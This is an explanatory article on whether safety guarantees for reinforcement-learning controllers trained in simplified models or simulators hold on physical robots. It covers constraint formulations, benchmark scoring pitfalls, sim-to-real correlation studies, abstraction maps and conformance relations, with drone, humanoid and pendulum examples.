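# Transferring safe reinforcement learning results from simplified models to physical systems

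## What it means to transfer a safety result

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, gets a score for what happens, and shifts towards the actions that score well. Safe reinforcement learning adds a requirement that the controller must meet besides scoring well, such as keeping a robot upright or a car in its lane. Trials on real hardware are slow and can damage equipment, so engineers often train in simulation, and the simulation is often much simpler than the machine. Whatever they prove or measure about safety then holds for the simulation. Transferring the result means showing that it also holds, perhaps in a weaker form, for the machine.

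*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies a small case where a safety result can fail to transfer. A drone flying in a vertical plane has to reach a goal 9 metres along and 9 metres up without going past a wall that also stands 9 metres along, so the goal lies on the wall. The drone moves sideways by tilting and brakes by tilting the other way. In the training model, the tilt, or pitch angle, instantly takes whatever value the controller asks for. A real drone takes time to tilt, and it keeps flying towards the wall while it does.

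An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a drone approaches a wall at 2 m/s with just enough thrust to hover, and the controller commands a backward tilt of 20 degrees. In the model, the drone tilts instantly, slows at 9.81 × sin 20° ≈ 3.4 m/s², and stops in about 0.6 m. A controller that brakes 0.7 m before the wall therefore always stops the drone with 0.1 m to spare. If the drone instead takes 0.3 seconds to tilt, and we treat it as level until then, it travels another 0.6 m before it starts to slow. It now needs about 1.2 m to stop, which is 0.5 m more than it has, so it hits the wall.

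### The model, the machine and the policy

The state of a system is the list of numbers that fixes what it can do next, and the length of the list is the system's dimension. The full drone has six: horizontal position and speed, height and vertical speed, pitch angle, and the rate at which the pitch changes. Its rotors supply a thrust F and a turning moment M. With mass m, moment of inertia J, gravity g and pitch θ, the motion is:

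- horizontal acceleration = (F/m) · sin θ
- vertical acceleration = (F/m) · cos θ − g
- pitch acceleration = M/J

The training model drops the last equation and the last two numbers of the state, and treats θ as an input. It is the simplified model. The target system is the physical machine, with its surroundings, for which someone wants the safety claim. An abstraction map turns a state of the target system into a state of the simplified model; here it just deletes pitch and pitch rate. (In the study itself the six-number drone is also a simulation, standing in for a machine.)

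A policy is the learned rule that picks an action from the current state, usually a neural network. The drone's policy reads four numbers every 0.05 seconds and outputs a pitch angle. An inner-loop controller, a fast conventional controller on the drone, then computes the moment needed to follow that angle. The reward at each step is minus the squared distance to the goal divided by 100, plus a bonus of 10 within 0.1 m of the goal. The sum over a run is the return. Many algorithms discount the return by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Training alternates between running the policy and adjusting the network so that actions with a higher return become more likely.

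The mathematical framework for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, a distribution of starting states and a run length. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The four-number model has this property by construction. The six-number drone lacks it when viewed through the abstraction map. Two drones at the same place and speed, given the same command, will move differently if one leans forward and the other leans back, but the policy receives the same input for both.

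A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost and a limit on the expected sum of safety costs that a policy may incur. The drone's safety cost is 1 for each step beyond the wall and 0 otherwise. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay within the limit. A common method, which Rabiei and colleagues use, trains the policy on reward minus λ times the safety cost. The algorithm raises λ when runs incur more safety cost than the limit allows and lowers it when they incur less. A simpler alternative is to include a fixed penalty in the reward. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed penalty with the right weight did about as well as their constrained method on a humanoid robot's squatting task. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they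 saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in the model or simulator and how it behaves on the target system. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from the difference between the two environments, since a robust policy can behave alike in both even when they differ considerably. They consider an exact copy of the physics neither attainable nor necessary. Their list of common causes of the gap includes the drone's problem. Most simulators let motors deliver torque instantly and in proportion to the command, while real motors lag, have dead zones, and often sit behind filters that the user cannot inspect.

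Aljalbout and colleagues measure the performance gap as the difference in expected return, which can be badly misleading about safety. In the drone task, the bonus covers a disc around a goal on the wall, so half the disc is on the forbidden side. A drone hovering 5 cm short of the wall earns the same reward as one hovering 5 cm past it. The gap in return is therefore zero, but the drone past the wall incurs a safety cost at every step.

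### Three claims that all go by the name of safety

The constraint in a constrained Markov decision process is a claim about an average. Over many runs, the mean total of the safety costs stays at or below the limit d:

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this formulation among the most popular, partly because it has the same structure as the return and so works with the same algorithms. It is also weak, because every run may contain a violation as long as the total stays under the limit, as *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) points out. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) places it in the lowest of three safety levels, where the method only encourages safety.

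Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.1 and each step beyond the wall adds a cost of 1. One policy crosses the wall for a single step in 1 run out of 10. Another crosses in 1 run out of 100 but stays beyond the wall for ten steps. Both have an expected cost of 0.1. They are equally good if the wall is a line on the floor and what matters is time spent on the wrong side, but if the wall is concrete, the first policy is ten times as likely to wreck the drone.

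When the walls are concrete, the natural safety claim is a bound on the probability of any violation over a fixed time. Chen and colleagues call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state from step 0 to step T is safe. By this definition, the two policies above have violation probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01.

Limiting the probability of any violation over a fixed time is much stricter than limiting it at each step, which is all that the middle safety level of Brunke and colleagues requires. If each of 200 steps independently has a 1% chance of violation, 87% of runs will contain at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The risk also accumulates across runs. If each run has a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 100 independent runs is 63%.

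A limit on expected cost also bounds the probability of any violation during a run, if each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted. Any run with a violation has a total cost of at least 1, so the fraction of such runs cannot exceed the mean cost. An expected cost of at most 0.1 therefore means a violation in at most 1 run out of 10. A bound on the probability does not imply the same limit on expected cost. A policy that takes ten unsafe steps in 1 run out of 100, and none in the others, has a violation probability of 0.01 but an expected cost of 0.1. It meets a probability bound of 0.05 but would be ruled out by a cost limit of 0.05. Using a cost limit to enforce a probability bound may therefore produce a more cautious policy than the requirement called for.

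The two conditions, no discount and a cost that counts steps, are easy to violate in practice. If runs last 500 steps and the discount is γ = 0.99, a policy that crosses the wall at the last step of every run has a discounted cost of 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.007, and looks nearly perfect. Mestres and colleagues show that, in general, a discounted limit designed for a violation probability of δ guarantees only that the probability is at most δ·κ, where κ is the average of γ^(−t) over the steps of the run. In this example κ is about 30, so a limit designed for 0.1 gives an upper bound of 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Dividing the limit by κ restores the guarantee but makes the constraint much stricter. They still use a discount in their own experiments because it trained better.

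The drone study makes a related error by applying the same limit, δ, to different quantities in its proof and its training. The proof applies it to the undiscounted sum of costs, while the training procedure compares δ = 0.025 with the discounted cost averaged over the steps of a run. In a run of 200 steps, an average of 0.025 corresponds to at least five unsafe steps, but the proof allows an expected total of only 0.025. Chen and colleagues also use an average, but they divide the tolerance by the number of steps, which would give a limit of 0.000125 here. The trained policy may well be far safer than its training limit required, but that limit alone does not support the probability in the theorem.

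The remaining kind of claim states, without using probabilities, that no violation occurs under any disturbance within a given range, called the uncertainty set. Engineers usually establish it by computing a reachable set, which contains every state possible at a given time under any allowed disturbance. For example, a drone might start between 5.0 and 5.2 m along a line, moving at 0.9 to 1.1 m/s toward a wall at 9 m, with gusts that can speed it up or slow it down by at most 0.5 m/s². After one second it is between 5.65 and 6.55 m along, so no gust in the range can have carried it into the wall by then. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) explains that computing such a set has the same effect as simulating every possible disturbance, which can't be done one run at a time because there are uncountably many.

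The exact set cannot be computed for most systems, so most methods compute a larger set that certainly contains it, which *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) calls an over-approximation. If the larger set misses the wall, the drone will too, but the set may touch the wall even when the drone would not, which causes a false alarm. This kind of claim can even cover unlimited time. A system never leaves a safe region if every state in the region leads back into it under every allowed disturbance, a property that *A Set-Based Approach for Robust Control Co-Design* (2023) defines as robust positive invariance. Probability claims generally need a fixed time because, as Rabiei and colleagues note, unbounded noise will eventually push most systems out of any region.

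A claim without probabilities is the strongest of the three within its range of disturbances, but it guarantees nothing outside that range. If gusts stay within the range for a whole run with probability 0.999, the violation probability is at most 0.001, but no such bound follows if nobody knows how often gusts exceed the range. The range must also include the model's own errors. A reachable set computed for the four-number drone can stay clear of the wall while the six-number drone hits it, because the disturbances don't account for the time needed to turn.

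### The four parts of a transfer claim

A claim that a safety result transfers to a physical system has to specify the policy, the safety requirement, how the model relates to the system, and the operating conditions. If it omits one, someone usually guesses it later.

The network and the inner-loop controller fly the drone together, so a description of the policy must include both. With a sluggish inner loop, the same network could hit a wall it would otherwise avoid. Aljalbout and colleagues also warn about mismatched control rates, missing filters, and safety checks that exist on the robot but not in the simulator. All of these belong to the policy as the machine runs it.

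The safety requirement consists of the unsafe states, the kind of claim made about them, the number in that claim and how long the claim holds. It also has to make sense on the physical machine. The drone's wall constraint applies only to its centre of mass, so a drone with arms 0.25 m long can touch the wall when its centre is at 8.75 m, while the model still counts it as safe. The model's safe set doesn't limit pitch, so there is no tilt limit to transfer. Rabiei and colleagues suggest leaving that limit to the inner-loop controller.

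Most of the difficulty lies in how the model relates to the machine. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) allow a proof to use a simplified model only if the model covers every aspect relevant to safety and is conformant, meaning that its possible behaviors include everything the target system can do. The drone model fails this test as it stands. Rabiei and colleagues instead accept a lower probability of safety on the full drone. The reduction depends on how closely the inner-loop controller tracks the commanded pitch.

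Operating conditions are the starting states, disturbances, loads and surroundings for which the rest of the safety result holds. Brunke and colleagues point out that a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions in the problem's formulation. Some of these assumptions are easy to overlook. For example, a battery's voltage drops with load and age, which reduces the torque the motors can deliver, so a drone that turned fast enough in the morning may not do so in the afternoon.

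A complete claim for the drone, again with invented numbers, might be that this network, with this pitch controller, keeps the centre of mass short of the wall for 10 seconds with probability at least 0.95. The claim would assume that the pitch stays on average within 2 degrees of the command, the drone starts level and slower than 1 m/s, the wind stays under 3 m/s, and the battery is above half charge. An engineer can check each of these conditions, and an argument must show that the probability follows from them.

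Published results seldom come in this form. Mestres and colleagues trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone in simulation, then ran them on the hardware without further training. Their requirement for walking is exact: a base height of at least 0.67 m, limits on roll and pitch, and a centre of pressure inside the area that the feet support. However, the violation rates come from simulation. To connect the simulation to the machine, they rely on domain randomisation, which means training in a simulator whose physical parameters vary at random. They report that the hardware drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena. They also state that their experiments do not meet some assumptions of their theorems, including the required number of runs per update. The hardware flights are good evidence that such policies can work on real machines, but they do not measure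 how often the policies would fail there.

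## Reading a benchmark result before relying on it

Safe reinforcement learning methods usually come with results from a benchmark, a fixed set of simulated tasks with rules for scoring them. An engineer who finds a promising method starts with a table of rewards and costs, and has to work out how much of it applies to a real machine.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) set the pattern for these benchmarks by putting simple simulated robots in an arena and assigning a cost when they ran into hazards. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected researchers to move towards training directly in the real world, because some of its complexities are so hard to simulate. They were concerned with the mistakes a learner makes during training, which is a separate issue from whether a finished policy stays safe when it moves to a different machine.

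Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite in *Safety-Gymnasium*, added new bodies and tasks, and tested 16 algorithms across 54 environments. They warned that the results might not carry over well to complex real applications, and left trials on physical robots to future work. In *CRAX*, the most recent suite, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved the whole simulation onto graphics processors. The suite has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They used it to compare seven safe learning methods with one that ignores safety.

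### Two tasks in detail

The half-cheetah is a two-legged runner with six motors that moves only in a vertical plane, so it can't fall sideways. It earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every step on which its forward speed exceeds 3.21 m/s. A step at 3.22 m/s therefore incurs the same cost as a step at 6 m/s. In CRAX, an episode lasts 2,000 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 100 seconds, and the usual cost limit is 25 per episode, which allows 1.25 seconds of speeding.

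Tomilin and colleagues set the speed limit for each body relative to the speed that an unconstrained policy reaches on it, and the harder levels use 75% and 50% of that. The figure of 3.21 m/s is therefore unrelated to danger, and the task tests whether a method can hold back a policy that would otherwise go faster. Ji and colleagues found that PPO, a standard training algorithm that ignores costs, had an average cost of 933 per episode on their half-cheetah. PPOLag, which adds the adjustable penalty λ described in the previous section, reduced the cost to 0 but also reduced the reward by 57%.

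In the other task, a small sphere that can move in any direction on a floor has to reach a goal, which then jumps to a new random place. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026), which used simulators even for its "real" environments, describes the cost as 1 when the robot enters any of 16 hazard regions. But CRAX's own description lists 12 hazards at the easiest level, and 8 regions plus 8 solid obstacles at the next. In that description, the cost of a round region also depends on depth, rising from zero at the edge to its maximum at the centre.

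The difference between flat and graded costs matters when comparing two tables of results. Suppose the maximum cost is 1 per step and a robot clips a region at nine tenths of its radius. A cost limit of 25 allows 25 such steps with the flat cost but 250 with the graded cost, which is only 0.1 at that distance. Tomilin and colleagues state that their scores on this task are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium numbers, even though the task has the same name.

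### How the bodies compare with real machines

Some benchmark bodies are not much simpler than real robots when measured by their number of dimensions. Each joint adds an angle and a speed. A body that moves freely in space adds six numbers for its position and orientation and six for how fast they change, while a body that moves in a plane adds three of each. The action and observation sizes for the simulated bodies below come from Tomilin and colleagues. The other numbers are calculated from these counts, and the last three rows describe generic machines rather than particular products.

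| Body | Actions | Positions and speeds | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot (simulated) | 2 | 6 | 62 |
| Half-cheetah (simulated) | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Two-link arm (simulated) | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Four-legged "ant" (simulated) | 8 | 28 | 27 |
| Humanoid (simulated) | 17 | 46 | 376 |
| Arm with seven joints | 7 | 14 | depends on sensors |
| Quadruped, three motors per leg | 12 | 36 | depends on sensors |
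| Humanoid with 29 joints | 29 | 70 | depends on sensors |

The simulated humanoid has more mechanical dimensions than the real quadruped, but the two groups differ in what this count leaves out. If the quadruped's motors respond two control steps after each command, its next state also depends on the last two commands, which add 24 numbers to its 36 mechanical dimensions. Motor temperature, gear slack and battery voltage add more, and the effort of verifying a system grows steeply with its dimension.

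The two robots also receive different kinds of observations. The point robot finds goals and hazards through a simulated lidar and compass, which is fairly realistic. The humanoid's observation is a list of 376 numbers that includes the inertias of its body parts and the forces in its actuators. A physical humanoid would have to estimate many of these from a model of itself, and the estimates would be wrong whenever it picked something up.

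### What a score establishes

Tomilin and colleagues trained each method ten times per task, for 500 million steps each time, with a different seed for the random number generator. They report the final policy's undiscounted cost, averaged over 128 evaluation episodes, although an appendix says that the reported costs come from training episodes. They count a method as safe on a task if its average cost is below 25. Both kinds of episode run in the same simulator used for training.

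The score therefore estimates the mean cost a method produces in that simulator with those settings. It avoids the discounting problem described in the previous section, but a cost limit of 25 allows a violation in every run.

Averaging over seeds can also hide an unsafe policy. If nine training runs produce policies with a cost of 10 and the tenth produces one with a cost of 150, the mean is 24 and the method passes. But an engineer puts only one policy on the robot, and might pick the one with a cost of 150.

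The measurements are also too imprecise to separate methods that score close to the pass mark. On the easiest version of the point robot's task, PPOLag had a mean cost of 24.9 and counts as safe. FOCOPS, a method that limits how far each update can move the policy, earned more reward at a cost of 25.1 and counts as unsafe. The uncertainty on this task is around 5% of the mean, or roughly 1.2, which is much larger than the 0.2 difference between them. Results on harder tasks are noisier. Averaged over tasks, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than twenty because the first three runs happened to have similar results.

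So many costs are near 25 because the penalty λ falls whenever the policy's cost is below the limit, so training tends to push the cost up to the limit. That is reasonable in a simulator but leaves no margin for a machine that behaves slightly worse. One remedy is to train with a tighter limit. When Tomilin and colleagues tried limits of 15, 25 and 35, PPOLag adapted to each, but tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it.

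A pass can also mean very little. In one task, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, and at the easiest level plain PPO, which has no safety training, passes with a cost of 20.2. In another, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping most of its feet off the ground. At the hardest level, PPOLag and FOCOPS pass easily, with costs of 1.4 and 1.3, but they avoid the cost by failing to do the task, and both earn a reward of 0.0.

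The simulator may also leave out physical effects that matter on a real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues noted that most simulators let motors respond instantly. A policy tested only in such a simulator hasn't been tested with motor delay, a worn gearbox or a loose foot pad. The accelerated version of the physics engine behind CRAX doesn't yet support some types of collision. In the block-pushing task, the block passes freely through hazards and only the robot's own contact with them is penalized, so a policy could learn to push the block straight through a hazard.

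Some suites can test for a few of these problems. For example, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) can inject repeatable disturbances into a robot's inputs, measurements and inertial properties such as mass. This can show whether a policy fails with a payload 10% heavier than in training before anyone tries it on a physical robot. The tests cover only the disturbances that someone thought to include.

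### Whether simulated scores predict hardware

Running the same policies in the simulator and on the robot directly tests how well simulated scores predict real performance. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports that early studies of this kind found that good simulated performance did not guarantee good real performance. Their lesson was to check a simulator against paired simulated and real measurements instead of trusting it because it looks realistic.

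Researchers usually summarise comparisons of simulated and real scores with three numbers. Pearson's r is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope and height. Spearman's correlation is 1 when both sets of scores rank the policies in the same order. The mean maximum rank violation is each policy's largest real-world difference from any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, averaged over all policies. If three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time, and the simulator swaps the first two, the result is (10 + 10 + 0)/3, or about 6.7 percentage points.

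Recent results look very good by these measures. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaced the physical robot with a neural network that simulates what happens next, and compared the simulated results of eight policies with their places on a leaderboard of real trials. Pearson's r was 0.989 and Spearman's correlation was 0.970. The two rankings were close but not identical, since swapping one pair of neighbours in a ranking of eight gives a Spearman's correlation of 0.976. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reached correlations of 0.96 and 0.98 on picking up objects, using 752 real trials. It had fewer real trials for opening and closing things, and those correlations were positive but much less certain. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports an r of 0.91 over three tasks, with the ranking of policies preserved.

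Some of the comparisons cover only a few policies. *DREAM* (2026) ran the same three policies on a robot and in a reconstruction of its workspace. It reports an r of 0.98 on one task and 0.99 on another, with no pair in the wrong order. But with only three policies, a random ranking is right one time in six, and three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers give an r of at least 0.98 about 6% of the time. Getting the same result on two tasks makes luck less likely. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) made a matched comparison on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, where two policies succeeded in both simulation and reality and a third failed in both. It explains that the exact objects, textures and camera positions of a simulated scene are very hard to recreate accurately and without bias. These studies also mostly come from the people who built the simulator, who had a strong reason to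 keep improving it until its results matched the real ones.

I would still accept them as decent evidence that a carefully matched simulator can rank policies.

A safety claim includes a number, such as a success rate, so ranking policies correctly is not enough to support it. In *DREAM*, simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success, which is at least a cautious error. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly higher than real ones. Both simulators rank policies well, but neither gives the real success rate directly.

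A simulator can rank policies correctly and still greatly understate their risk. In an invented example, three policies break a safety rule in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of simulated runs, and in 5%, 10% and 15% of runs on the robot. Pearson's r and Spearman's correlation are both 1 and the rank violation is 0, but each policy breaks the rule 50 times as often on the robot as in simulation.

The correlations above are also all about success at handling objects, not safety costs. A few dozen trials are enough to measure success rates between 20% and 90%. But a policy that does something dangerous in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of completing 20 trials safely, so a study of ordinary size would have nothing to correlate. The half-cheetah also isn't a model of any particular machine, so there is no robot to compare it with.

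Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, took an approach that suits safety better. They score each run by its margin, a number that is positive when the robot meets its requirement, such as its distance from an obstacle. One search looks for the test conditions with the smallest average margin in simulation. Another looks for the conditions where the simulated and real margins differ most on average, which requires runs on the robot. Then:

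smallest real margin ≥ smallest simulated margin − largest difference

If the simulated robot keeps at least 12 cm of clearance and the real robot's clearance never differs from that of the simulated one by more than 5 cm, the real robot keeps at least 7 cm. These clearances are averages over repeated runs under the same conditions, so a single run can do worse. If each search gives a valid bound with probability 0.95, the result holds with probability about 0.90. The proof also assumes that the clearance varies smoothly with the test conditions, and the user has to supply a limit on how sharply it can vary. Akella and colleagues applied the method to a Unitree A1 quadruped walking in several environments, and report that the environments could be told apart by the size of the gap between simulation and hardware.

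### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful, mainly because simulated experiments are quick to repeat, whereas no laboratory could run trillions of steps on a physical robot. On the three tasks that both suites share, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at between 3,000 and 20,000 simulation steps per second, and CRAX reached about a million on two of them. Tomilin and colleagues ran their full comparison in two weeks on a single graphics processor, and estimate that it would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

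Repeating a benchmark with one setting changed can reverse a published ranking. In the main comparison on the block-pushing task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 64.3 and PPOLag earned 26.6. Tomilin and colleagues then varied PPO's clip range, a setting that limits how much an update can change the policy and has nothing to do with safety. In these shorter runs, reducing the clip range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPOLag's reward from 25.3 to 81.2 at almost the same safety cost, while FOCOPS earned 50.3 with its standard settings. The gap between the two methods in the main table therefore mostly reflects the clip range, and the table alone is a poor basis for choosing between them.

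Benchmarks are most useful for ruling methods out. PPOSauté keeps the policy informed of how much of its safety allowance remains. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, its mean cost was 480.5 against a limit of 25, even after 500 million training steps in the simulator. A real humanoid probably wouldn't be easier. Bad settings might explain such a failure, so it helps that Tomilin and colleagues also tuned the method on other tasks. On the point robot's task, one change cut its cost from 93.6 to 0.2, but the reward fell from 34.6 to −0.6. Every method also did badly when learning from camera images, and on five of the eight tasks none learned anything meaningful, even with safety ignored. A camera-only policy for similar tasks would therefore need other evidence to support it.

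### Questions for one published result

In the easiest version of CRAX's humanoid speed-limit task, PPOLag earned a reward of 2,443 with a mean cost of 12.0, less than half the cost limit. Of the bodies in the suite, the humanoid most resembles an expensive robot. The result looks strong enough to build on, so it is a good one to question.

1. What does the cost count? It counts steps faster than 1.41 m/s. A full episode lasts 30 seconds, and a cost of 12 means speeding for 0.18 seconds of it. Falling over costs nothing. It ends the episode, which also stops any further cost from building up, so a humanoid that falls early can look safer than one that keeps walking.
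2. Would a policy without safety training have failed? Yes, by a wide margin. Plain PPO had a cost of 1,153, so the method clearly did something.
3. Does the policy still do the job? It earned 45% of PPO's reward. Some loss is unavoidable when the reward is for speed and the constraint limits speed.
4. How much do the training runs vary? The table gives a mean over ten seeds. That doesn't reveal whether one of the ten policies went over 25.
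5. Was it safe during training? No. PPOLag exceeded the limit on this task before it settled below it, which rules out simply continuing the same training on hardware.
6. Could a real robot supply the inputs? Not directly, since they include inertias and actuator forces.
7. Has anyone run the policy on a machine, or in a simulator other than the one that trained it? Tomilin and colleagues report no such test. They did compare CRAX with Safety-Gymnasium on the ant's speed-limit task, and the rewards and costs came out similar, but they trained separate policies in each and did not move one across.

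An engineer with a real humanoid robot could reasonably conclude from this result that PPOLag is worth trying before PPOSauté. But the safety claim should not include the cost of 12.0 or any failure probability derived from it, because the figures in that claim have to come from a model that someone has matched to the robot.

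## Choosing what the simplified model keeps and how it must match

To match a model to a robot, engineers must decide which of the robot's quantities the model keeps and what counts as agreement between the two. These decisions depend on each other because whatever the model leaves out becomes uncertainty that it has to allow for. Engineers still have to leave a lot out because, as Rausch and Oehlerking (2018) point out in *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, formal methods for systems combining software and physics only scale to very abstract models.

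### What the abstraction map loses

In *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, Deng, Li and Hanna (2026) use an abstraction map φ to simplify the state of the NAO, a small humanoid robot. The full state s has 30 numbers, including the robot's joint configuration. The simplified model treats the robot as a point on the floor and keeps only its position and velocity, so φ(s) = (x, y, v_x, v_y).

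Suppose one NAO is walking steadily, while another has just changed direction sharply and is about to tip over. If they have the same position and velocity, φ gives the same four numbers for both, much as the drone's model represented forward and backward leans the same way. But the second robot has to catch its balance, while the first can keep walking.

As with the drone, the Markov property is lost. On the real robot, the previous abstract state and action help to predict the next abstract state, even when the current ones are known:

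P(φ(s_{k+1}) | φ(s_k), a_k) ≠ P(φ(s_{k+1}) | φ(s_k), a_k, φ(s_{k−1}), a_{k−1})

When Deng and colleagues gave the same velocity commands to the point model and to a physical NAO robot, the model followed them perfectly but the robot deviated considerably.

Recorded data cannot fix this by correcting the model until its next state matches the robot's, because there is no single next state to match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forward command moves the robot 10 cm in half a second when it is steady and 2 cm when it is unsteady. If the robot is steady in 90% of the recordings, the best average prediction is 9.2 cm. If the recordings come from a policy that turns sharply and the robot is unsteady in half of them, it is 6 cm. The robot never moves either distance. Worse, the best-fitting model depends on which policy collected the data, and training will then produce a different policy.

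For safety, φ should also map two full states to the same abstract state only if both are safe or both are unsafe. "Stay away from the stairs" meets this condition for the NAO, at least if the required distance from the robot's centre allows for its arms. "Don't fall over" does not, because a NAO lying still on the floor can have the same position and velocity as one standing still. Treating an abstract state as unsafe whenever any matching full state is unsafe would rule out the whole floor, since the robot could be lying anywhere on it. The model has to keep something like the height and tilt of the torso, or someone has to show separately that the walking controller keeps the robot upright.

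Deng and colleagues assume that φ is known and consider this a mild assumption because many robots already estimate such quantities from their sensors. For a safety claim, errors in those estimates belong in the uncertainty set.

### Remembering the past or allowing several futures

One remedy for the lost Markov property is to let the model's next state depend on earlier states and actions. Deng and colleagues do this with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past states and actions, and use it to correct the simulator in which they train the policy. The model can then use a sharp turn half a second earlier as a sign that the robot may be unsteady.

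For a proof, however, the summary is part of the model's state. If the current position and velocity take four numbers, and the model also stores the last five positions and velocities and five commands of two numbers each, the state has 4 + 5 × (4 + 2) = 34 numbers. That is more than the 30 that the abstraction map was supposed to reduce.

The other remedy keeps the four numbers but gives a set of possible next states. In the example, the model would allow any movement between 2 and 10 cm, which covers steady and unsteady robots in any proportion. However, the model then treats the robot as possibly unsteady at every step. Over ten steps it allows a total movement of anywhere from 20 cm to 1 m, although a real robot would probably either recover or fall long before then.

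A history is therefore the natural choice for training a policy that performs well, and a set for proving that nothing bad can happen. The two can also be combined, since even a short history may shrink the set.

### Three conformance relations

When a model allows several futures, there are different ways to define whether they cover what the machine does. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) define three conformance relations in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*. Each relation compares the target system with the model on the same test case, which consists of an intended starting state and an intended sequence of inputs, and must hold for every test case in which the system may operate. The actual starting state and inputs may deviate from the intended ones, so both the system and the model can produce many traces for one test case.

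From weakest to strongest, the relations are:

- Reachset conformance: Y_k(target) ⊆ Y_k(model) at every step k, where Y_k is the set of outputs possible at that step.
- Trace conformance: T(target) ⊆ T(model), where T is the set of all possible output traces.
- Simulation conformance: Z(target) ⊆ Z(model), where Z is the set of all possible traces that record the states as well as the outputs.

The outputs are the quantities that someone measures and wants to make claims about, such as the position of a drone. The states also include whatever else the model needs to predict them, such as the drone's speed. (The word "simulation" here means that one system can imitate another step by step. It has nothing to do with physics simulators.)

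Under reachset conformance, if the model can't reach an output at some time, neither can the machine, so safety properties of the outputs carry over. Properties written in reachset temporal logic, a formal language for statements about reachable sets over time, carry over too. Trace conformance also preserves properties about the order of events within a run, such as "whenever the robot enters the crossing, it leaves within five seconds". Simulation conformance also preserves properties of the states, so it could support a limit on a drone's pitch rate even if the outputs include only its position.

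The stronger relation, simulation conformance, also needs more data because it requires measuring the full state at every step. Reachset and trace conformance need only recorded outputs, along with the intended starting states and inputs. Lützow and colleagues assume that the target and the model have the same state variables, so with a simplified model the state to measure is φ(s). For the NAO, that would be position and velocity but not the joints.

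Simulation conformance is easier to check than its definition suggests. Because the model can restart from each measured state, it is enough to check that the model allows each recorded step. If it does, the steps form a complete run of the model. This works even though φ(s) lacks the Markov property on the real robot, provided the model's set of next states includes every state that could follow from any full state φ(s) might represent.

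No finite number of recordings can prove that any of these relations holds for a physical machine. Lützow and Althoff (2024) explain in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* that one can check reachset conformance for the given samples but not prove it in general. However, a single recorded output outside the reachable set disproves it.

### A resting pendulum

Lützow and colleagues use a pendulum to show how reachset and trace conformance differ. In their model, the angle and speed change in steps of length Δt:

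- next angle = angle + Δt · speed + w
- next speed = speed + Δt · (τ − (g/l) · sin(angle))

Here g is gravity, l the pendulum's length, τ the torque (scaled so that it acts as an acceleration) and w a disturbance. The pendulum starts at rest, hanging straight down, and the torque stays at zero. The only uncertainty is a disturbance in the first step, which moves the angle by +a or −a, where a is 2°.

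After one step, the angle is 2° or −2°. The speed is still zero, because the model computed it from the starting angle, where gravity has no sideways effect, so the angle does not change at the second step. The model therefore has only two runs, (2°, 2°) and (−2°, −2°).

Suppose someone records (2°, −2°) on the real pendulum. The reachable set is {−2°, 2°} at both steps, so both measurements are inside it and the recording passes the reachset check. But no single run of the model goes from 2° to −2°, since the first angle matches one run and the second matches the other.

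As Rausch and Oehlerking define it, trace conformance requires that each trace of the machine have a single model trace that matches it at all times. Reachset conformance requires only that some model trace match it at each time, and that trace can differ from one time to the next.

Reachset conformance transfers some properties of the pendulum model to the machine, but not all. In the model, the angle never exceeds 3° during these two steps, and this also holds for any reachset conformant machine. The model's angle also doesn't change between the first and second steps, but a machine that produces (2°, −2°) is reachset conformant even though its angle changes by 4°.

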